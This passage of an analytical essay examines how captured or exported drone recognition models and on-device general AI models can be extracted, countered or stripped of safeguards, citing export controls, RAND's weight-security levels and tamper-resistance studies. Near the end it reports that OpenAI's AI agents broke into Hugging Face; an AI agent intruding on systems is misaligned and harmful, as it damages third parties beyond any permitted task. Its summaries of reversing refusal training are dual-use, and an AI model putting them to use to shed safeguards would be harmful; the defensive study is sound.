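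More models also mean more chances for a dangerous mistake to get through testing. If each of five models independently has a 2 per cent chance of containing one, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10 per cent. But each mistake would affect only a fifth of the drones, and the army could ground those while the others kept flying.

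## What changes when the weapons are given or sold to partners?

Once a supplier gives or sells its drones to a partner, an enemy can capture the supplier's model without fighting the supplier. In the earlier Hornet example, Russia recovered a readable drone about every nine days, and would do so even if the US Army flew none. If American Hornets carry the same weights as Ukraine's, any paint that works against Ukraine's drones will also work against the American ones.

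Each new user adds depots, workshops and laptops from which somebody could copy the model, and the supplier guards none of them. The supplier can't collect wrecks from a partner's front, and it may not hear of a loss for weeks. In 1958, China took apart a Sidewinder missile that the United States had supplied to Taiwan's air force.

### One drone in several armies

American soldiers were training with the Hornet by spring 2026, but the evidence doesn't show that the US Army had adopted it as standard equipment. Army photographers recorded a demonstration in Germany on 25 March (Dixon (2026), in *Hornet Drone UAS training in GTA*) and a launch in Lithuania on 3 May (Honce (2026), in *Emerging Technology*). Aeronaut reports that the Hornet also flew in the 2026 Balikatan exercise in the Philippines, against a target representing a Chinese amphibious vehicle.

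In May the Pentagon's counter-drone task force awarded the Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, a three-year contract worth up to $500 million. Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*, lists the Hornet among the products and says that American forces in the Central Command region, which includes the Middle East, were already using it. The Russian news site RIAMO claimed that the US Army had formally adopted the drone in May. But nobody had placed an order under the contract by early July, according to Roaten (2026), in *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*.

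American and Ukrainian Hornets could run different models even if their airframes are identical, but whether they do is not public. Perennial Autonomy also makes the Bumblebee, a small drone that rams other drones. CBS News' *82nd Airborne soldiers train on drone-countering maneuvers used in Ukraine* reports that the first version had made thousands of combat flights in Ukraine and that American soldiers were also training on it. The second version, which has automatic target recognition, had not yet gone into use. CBS News does not suggest that the maker was holding it back for secrecy, but until it flies in combat, the enemy cannot recover its recognition software from a wreck.

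A supplier that keeps its drones in storage may be worse off than the partner that is fighting with them. Ukraine has good reason to load a new model when Russian trucks appear in new paint, but drones in an American depot may still have the version that Russia captured last year. If Russia shared what it had learned with China, a Hornet in the Philippines could face a prepared enemy on its first day in combat. Paint designed for trucks might not hide a landing vehicle, but knowing the drone's radio bands and how to open its computer would still help China.

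### The AR3 that Russia said it captured

On 3 August 2026, Russian soldiers said they had brought down a Tekever AR3, a Portuguese reconnaissance drone that can fly for up to 16 hours, near the border in the Bryansk region. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Russian Forces intercept rare Portuguese Tekever AR3 recon drone* that they had damaged the engine but found the airframe and onboard equipment intact, and had sent the drone to a research institute. TASS gave no details of any software. SOL's *Rússia diz ter abatido drone português Tekever usado pela Ucrânia* (2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the claim, and the Romanian agency Mediafax found no confirmation of the capture or of any results.

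Tekever did not confirm the loss either. It replied, in ECO's *Análise detalhada de um sistema Tekever hoje não é um bom indicador* (2026), that it designs its systems assuming they will operate under permanent threat. It said that it protects critical information in several layers and updates its systems every few weeks, so that a captured drone shows only one configuration of a system that is still changing.

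Tekever's reply describes the right approach but does not specify what the updates change, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the approach applies to a model. Defence Industry Europe's *RAF introduces StormShroud* reports that the AR3 has had more than 100 design updates based on battlefield feedback, but those could include new antennas and stronger wings, which would leave any recognition model unchanged.

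Britain has a direct interest in this question because a fund it leads began supplying Tekever drones to Ukraine in 2023, and the Royal Air Force now flies Tekever's AR3. The RAF's StormShroud combines the AR3 with BriteStorm, a device for jamming and deceiving enemy radars, according to Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. FlightGlobal reports that the first order was for 24 aircraft. UK Defence Journal's *Britain's new StormShroud drones to jam enemy radars* reports that the AR3 and AR5 had already flown more than 10,000 hours for Ukraine by then, so Britain had to expect that Russia would recover an AR3 sooner or later. The British Army has since chosen the related AR5, in a deal that SOL values at up to €467 million over ten years. If the two types share software, the capture of one could compromise both British fleets.

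The StormShroud design suggests a way to limit the loss. A reconnaissance drone does not need the BriteStorm jammer, so Britain could leave it off Ukraine's aircraft, and Russia would then learn nothing about it from a wreck in Bryansk. A supplier could likewise store a recognition model on a removable module and give each user a different model.

### Controls on the model and controls on the drone

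The United States controls exports of weapons software as well as weapons. Under its International Traffic in Arms Regulations, software directly related to a weapon counts as technical data, so a company generally needs the State Department's approval to send it abroad, whether installed on a drone or over the internet. Helping a foreign customer develop or modify a weapon can also need approval, and that could include helping it retrain a model. European governments license exports of military software under similar control lists.

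Under the Pentagon's defence exportability programme, designers plan anti-tamper protection and versions with different capabilities while a weapon is still in development, because adding them to a finished design usually costs more. Countries have long exported weaker versions of their weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, sold its allies T-72 tanks with poorer armour than its own tanks had.

The controls differ in how far they reach the model:

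| Control | What it does | Does it protect a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Decides who may lawfully receive a weapon, its software or help with it | Before transfer, yes; after a capture, no |
| Anti-tamper | Delays an enemy who tries to read the memory | Yes, for a time |
| Reduced export version | Limits what the weapon contains | Yes, if the supplier really leaves the secret out |
| Retransfer consent | Makes the partner ask before passing on a weapon or its technical data | Only from partners who keep the rule |
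| End-use monitoring | Counts weapons and checks how the partner stores them | No |

*Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), by the Pentagon's inspector general, describes the strictest form of American monitoring. Officials assess the security of the partner's storage sites and check each weapon's serial number on delivery and then every year. In a war zone, the partner may do the inventory itself with barcode scanners. The items monitored this way in Ukraine ranged from night-vision goggles to the AIM-9X, a modern Sidewinder missile, and included two types of Switchblade attack drone.

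The inspectors found that in June 2023 counts were overdue for 60 per cent of the listed weapons, worth about $1 billion. By May 2024 this had fallen to 12 per cent, worth about $200 million, partly because the Ukrainians were reporting their own counts. The database still had no inventory record for 30 per cent of the weapons that had reached Ukraine through a third country, because the Pentagon and the State Department had not agreed on who should tell the monitoring offices about such transfers.

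A weapon whose count is overdue is not necessarily missing. Task & Purpose notes that the inspector general's earlier report, from January 2024, did not examine whether anyone had stolen or diverted weapons. The State Department, which monitors commercial sales and its own aid, had similar difficulties, and WTTL's *State Department OIG Releases Review on End-Use Monitoring in Ukraine* reports that the embassy in Kyiv made only limited in-person checks. Tracking was also incomplete in Israel, where the Pentagon had records for 44 per cent of such weapons in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025).

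Even a perfect count would miss a stolen model, because someone could copy a drone's memory and put the drone back on its shelf. Annual counts also suit expensive weapons better than cheap ones. The larger Switchblade costs about $202,000, so a partner can reasonably track each one. Ukraine reportedly uses more than 100 Hornets a day, so few of those in the depot at one annual count would still exist at the next.

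The records would be more useful if they included the model version on each drone and whether each lost drone exploded. The supplier could then estimate when the enemy first got a readable copy of each version (c in the earlier timing formula) and decide how soon to replace it.

### Ukrainian pictures in foreign models

Ukraine is now a supplier as well. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered companies from allied countries access to millions of combat videos for training AI models, DroneXL reports. As with Avengers Labs, the footage stays with the ministry. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says developers submit their code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. According to the article, the platform follows NIST security guidelines and major firms audit it every year.

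The trained models do leave, as they do for Ukrainian companies. This creates a small risk for the pictures, because a dishonest developer could submit code that makes a network memorise some of them. The 14-megabyte network in the earlier example could hold at most about 280 compressed pictures of 50 kilobytes each, with no room left to do anything else. A few pictures might be enough to reveal where a camera was or what it could see, although nobody could steal 5 million frames this way. The ministry would therefore need to inspect finished models as well as the code that produced them.

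Shared weaknesses are probably a bigger concern. A foreign company's model may fail in the same ways as a Ukrainian one if both were trained on the same frames. Russia might then learn to counter Ukrainian drones by studying a weapon that a partner lost on another front, or a file that a spy copied from a supplier in a country at peace. Ukraine could require encrypted storage and prompt reports of any loss as conditions of access to the frames, but it would be relying on the partner to comply, just as the United States relies on Ukraine to count missiles.

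Data may also flow back to the Hornet's maker. RIAMO repeats a claim by Oleg Tsaryov, a former Ukrainian politician, that about one Hornet in 25 carries a satellite terminal, mainly to record Russian vehicles for retraining the AI. Tsaryov offers no proof, but Shumlianskyi reports that a Hornet can use a Starlink terminal and, citing Russian industry sources, that the maker changes the design in response to combat experience. If the maker also retrains its model on this footage, the US Army benefits from Ukraine's flights, and Ukraine could reasonably ask for the improved model in return.

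### Four ways to hand over a model

| Design | What the enemy gets from the partner's wreck | What the partner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced model | A weaker model, possibly with the same blind spots as the full one | Accuracy or some types of target |
| Separate model for each partner | A model that only this partner uses | Easy exchange of drones with allies |
| Model that expires without updates | The whole model, if the memory is readable | Control over its own stock |
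| Training rights | The partner's own model | Little, but it needs data, engineers and testers |

A reduced export model protects only what the supplier has removed from the weights. Suppose the full detector recognises missile launchers and the supplier does not want the enemy to know how well. Hiding the launcher class in the software doesn't protect this information, because an engineer with the file can switch the class back on. Deleting the part of the last layer that scores launchers is better, but the earlier layers retain the features they learned, and a modest number of labelled pictures could restore the class. Training the export model without pictures of missile launchers is safest. Even then, if the two models share their other training pictures and starting weights, a disguise designed using the export model may also fool the full one.

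Giving each partner a separate model addresses that problem, provided that the models really differ. Disguises developed against a partner's model then threaten the supplier's own drones only if they also fool the supplier's model. Published rates for this kind of transfer between detectors range from 4 to 87 per cent. The supplier has both models, so it can measure the rate before it ships anything.

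Partners often need different models anyway. A detector for the Philippines has to find landing vehicles, while Ukraine's has to find trucks on supply roads. Sharing one model can also be dangerous. An American detector might treat every T-72 as an enemy tank, but in Ukraine both armies drive them. Giving each partner separate weights also helps to trace leaks, since a supplier that finds a copy of its model for sale can tell which partner lost it. The main drawback is the extra testing.

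A model that expires comes with a licence file containing an end date and the supplier's digital signature. The drone checks both when it starts up and won't load the model after that date. It needs a clock that the enemy can't turn back. Satellite time isn't enough on its own, because jammers can block or fake it.

An expiring licence does little to protect the weights, since an enemy who can read the drone's memory can get them before or after the licence expires. It does stop a captor from using a working drone to test paint month after month, and it keeps the partner from flying very old versions. But the partner has to keep renewing the licences. A partner with 12,000 drones in storage and a 90-day licence has to renew about 133 a day, even if it flies none of them. At five minutes each, that is 11 hours of work every day.

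A partner with training rights gets a starting model and the tools to retrain it. It can respond to new paint without waiting for the supplier, and its model gradually diverges from everyone else's, though the common starting point may leave shared weaknesses. The supplier loses control over what the model learns to attack. It also has to trust the partner to secure its servers, because an enemy who breaks into them gets the means to make new models, which it couldn't get from a wrecked weapon. The supplier can reduce that risk by running the training on its own platform, as Ukraine does, but then the partner depends on that platform.

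For a partner at war, a separate model with training rights looks best. The partner will lose drones every week whatever the supplier does, so a fast response matters more to both sides than a secret that may last a few months. A reduced model makes more sense for a customer at peace that has little need for the best version and might resell it.

### Depending on the supplier in a war

A partner's strongest objection is that a supplier who controls the updates can withhold them. In March 2025 the United States halted military aid to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing, and resumed both about a week later. If Ukraine's drones had carried 90-day licences with evenly spread end dates, the supplier could, without any announcement, have disabled about 8 per cent of the stock by withholding renewals for a week, or a third by withholding them for a month.

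Similar dependence already exists in air forces. Many countries that fly the American F-35 fighter rely on laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida for their radar libraries. An aircraft with an outdated library can still fly, but it may miss a new threat.

Tekever says Europe's defence depends on technology that Europeans develop, produce and control. That may reassure a European government worried about relying on Washington, but it offers Ukraine less reassurance, because Tekever, a Portuguese company, could also withhold an update, or Portugal's government could forbid one. A partner becomes independent of its supplier only when it can retrain and sign the models itself.

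An outdated model is usually much better than none, even after the enemy has captured it and found a countermeasure. Expiry can therefore hurt the partner even if, as suppliers can argue, the partner needs updates by then anyway. In the earlier example, drones facing an effective paint scheme still hit 41 times in 100, compared with 15 without onboard guidance. If the model expired, the partner would lose those 26 additional hits, or all 41 if the drone could not fly. At the least, an expired drone should fall back to manual control or a simple tracker.

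A better argument for expiry is that an enemy may capture a whole depot. When the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, the Taliban took over large stocks of weapons that the United States had supplied. If those stocks had included thousands of working drones with target recognition, an expiry date would have limited how long the Taliban could use them without modifying them.

The partner's defence ministry, rather than the supplier, could sign the renewals. A depot overrun by the enemy would still stop getting them, and the supplier could not disable the partner's weapons in the middle of a war. The supplier could also deliver several encrypted reserve models in advance and leave the keys with the ministry. The supplier would then lose a means of pressure on the partner, and a government that values that pressure more than the model's secrecy will probably refuse.

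## Does the same rule apply to capable AI models deployed on devices?

The rule applies to these models too. Replacing a lost model does a lot to protect a fleet of drones, but it helps much less with a capable general model. A company that ships such a model on phones or laptops puts the weights where others can copy them, just as a supplier does when it sells drones to a partner. So does an army that runs one on a computer in a command post. If the model can do something dangerous, anyone who copies it keeps that ability, and no update can recall the copy.

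### What the thief keeps

A captured detector is useful to the enemy mainly while the army keeps flying the same model, but a stolen general model remains useful for what it can do. Suppose a company ships a model that runs on laptops and is very good at finding flaws in software, and a criminal group copies it. The company can send every customer a new version the next day, but the group's copy will still find flaws.

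| | Drone's target detector | Capable general model |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gains | Ways to fool the drones, and a detector to retrain | Everything the model can do |
| Who suffers | Mostly the army that lost it | Possibly people with no connection to the developer |
| What a new version achieves | Restores much of the protection, if it differs enough | Nothing against the stolen copy |

A dangerous ability is more like a secret message than a cipher key. Changing the key protects future messages, but the enemy keeps what it has already read, just as it would keep the ability after capturing the model.

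Using a stolen model is also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, which RAND thinks they might infer from the structure of the weights.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had already given copies to outside researchers, and Mistral had given copies to early customers.

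### Safeguards that a thief can train away

Developers usually train general models to refuse harmful requests. When a model runs on their own servers, they can also monitor its use, filter its answers and ban users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, explains that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. Refusal training stays in the model, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

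*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study's explanation for this: retraining a finished model usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around its existing abilities, so a little more training can bring them back.

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against such tampering. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

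They then scored each model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. These scores show that none of the five added defences reliably kept the models refusing, but they don't measure how much real harm the models could do, because a convincing answer can still be wrong.

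Developers of such defences often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. Independent testers have found that the best survive only several hundred, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. Many defences for image classifiers had the same problem. A company preparing in case its weights are captured should therefore give the weights to hostile testers before it ships the model.

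### Leaving the knowledge out

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than training the model not to reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues listed terms common in texts about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8 to 9 per cent of the training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

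The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data, then tested them with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

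The result supports the earlier advice to leave sensitive pictures out of an export model's training, but it doesn't show that retraining can never restore the missing knowledge. The models originally learned from 550 billion tokens, and the retraining used only about 0.05 per cent as much text. A state with a larger collection could retrain them for longer.

The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material helped, but no defence the researchers tried held up when someone both retrained the model and supplied documents. Filtering may also suit some abilities better than others. Finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as repairing one, so a developer might struggle to remove a model's ability to find flaws without also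 removing its ability to repair them.

If an army trains a model on intelligence reports, the weights may retain parts of them, and an enemy who captures the laptop running the model may be able to extract them. Because a model can work with documents it never saw in training, the army could instead load an ordinary model and keep the reports beside it in an encrypted file. It could then update the reports every day without retraining, and the laptop could protect them by erasing the short decryption key before the enemy reached it.

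### What RAND's security levels assume

RAND's 2024 report, based on interviews with 32 experts, describes five security levels for the weights of the most advanced models. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's data centre, with encryption where practical |
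| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage only on servers, never on local devices, in guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, and software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
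| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network with no outside connection, and supervision of everyone who enters |

A model on a phone cannot meet level 2, because its weights are stored on the device by design. But RAND assumed that the models take up terabytes and that customers reach them over the internet, so it did not write the levels for phones. It also left out models whose weights are not critical to protect.

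A larger model is harder to steal unnoticed because it takes longer to copy. If hardware limits a server's outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days. A four-gigabyte model, which might fit on a phone, would take about 67 minutes.

Physical access matters even more for devices, because RAND's measures keep strangers away from the machine, and anyone can buy a phone and spend months taking it apart. In August 2021 a developer extracted NeuralHash, a network for matching photographs, from Apple's software and published a way to rebuild it. Others soon made pairs of different pictures that the network matched. An enemy would use a captured detector in much the same way, to design paint that fools it.

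RAND's level 4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor. Many of the experts thought this would greatly improve security, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it was not ready for everyday use. A phone would need a large protected area to do the same, and phone makers usually build these areas for much smaller secrets, such as keys and fingerprints. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, 250 times as much as the drone network in the earlier example. Even if a phone had enough room, this protection would only delay a thief, who could buy more phones to practise on.

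In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was not yet achievable. Its later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes purpose-built data centres that would reach level 5, and argues that developers could build them now with proven technology. Fixed software, limited connections and strict control of physical access would make them unsuitable for most customers, but the report recommends them for uses such as national security.

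An army could keep its most dangerous model in such a centre and let computers in the field send it questions. Each computer would have its own access key, which the army could cancel as soon as it lost the computer. Unlike the weights, an access key meets both conditions for a good secret. The arrangement fails when jamming cuts the connection. That is often tolerable for a staff officer, who can wait an hour for an answer, but not for a drone diving at a truck, which has only seconds.

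### How long is secrecy worth much?

Even a perfectly guarded model loses much of its advantage once anyone can download one that is equally good. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score strictly higher than the earlier closed one, the average lag was six months.

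The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four.

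Open models' lag is still short compared with the life of a device. If people use a phone for three years, a four-month lead covers only a ninth of that time. The phone's model may have no lead at all, because it has to be small. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match the best models from up to a year earlier. If open models trail by only four months, a thief could probably download a better model than the one on the phone. Hiding the phone's weights would then protect the company's business more than public safety.

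A lag of a few months between closed and open models can matter a great deal when an ability is dangerous. AISI found that the best open models it tested matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which they would lose if someone stole a leading model's weights on the day of its release. The average lag is also no basis for predicting when a particular ability will spread. Two closed models made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI did not claim to know whether future open models would match them.

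These estimates don't apply to secret knowledge. Open models will not learn an army's target list or the contents of its intelligence reports just because four months have passed. An army has to either keep such material out of a model's weights or protect the model for as long as the material stays sensitive.

### Should developers publish the weights?

Supporters of openness argue that scrutiny makes systems safer. Hall and colleagues call this the "many eyes" theory, and point out that companies that might once have sued outsiders for revealing flaws now pay them for such reports. AISI adds that customers can run open models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without worrying that the developer will withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

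The main objection is that a developer can't undo a release. Hall and colleagues' example of anonymised data supports both sides. Companies such as AOL and Netflix published user records with the names removed, and researchers showed that they could still identify people. Other organisations learned from the scrutiny to be more careful, but AOL and Netflix could not take back the copies people had already downloaded.

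The same disagreement came up after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself. Its chief, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

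Papadatos's point about speed is strong. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly. The fixes also have to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Drones stored in crates with an outdated model are exposed in a similar way.

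Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a developer to publish its model's weights. Publishing a cipher reveals how it works but not the messages it protects, whereas publishing weights also gives others all of the model's capabilities. A developer can get much of the benefit of scrutiny by publishing how its safeguards work and giving the weights to independent testers. But if a company thinks a model is too dangerous to publish, it shouldn't put that model on a phone either, because it has to assume that someone will extract it.
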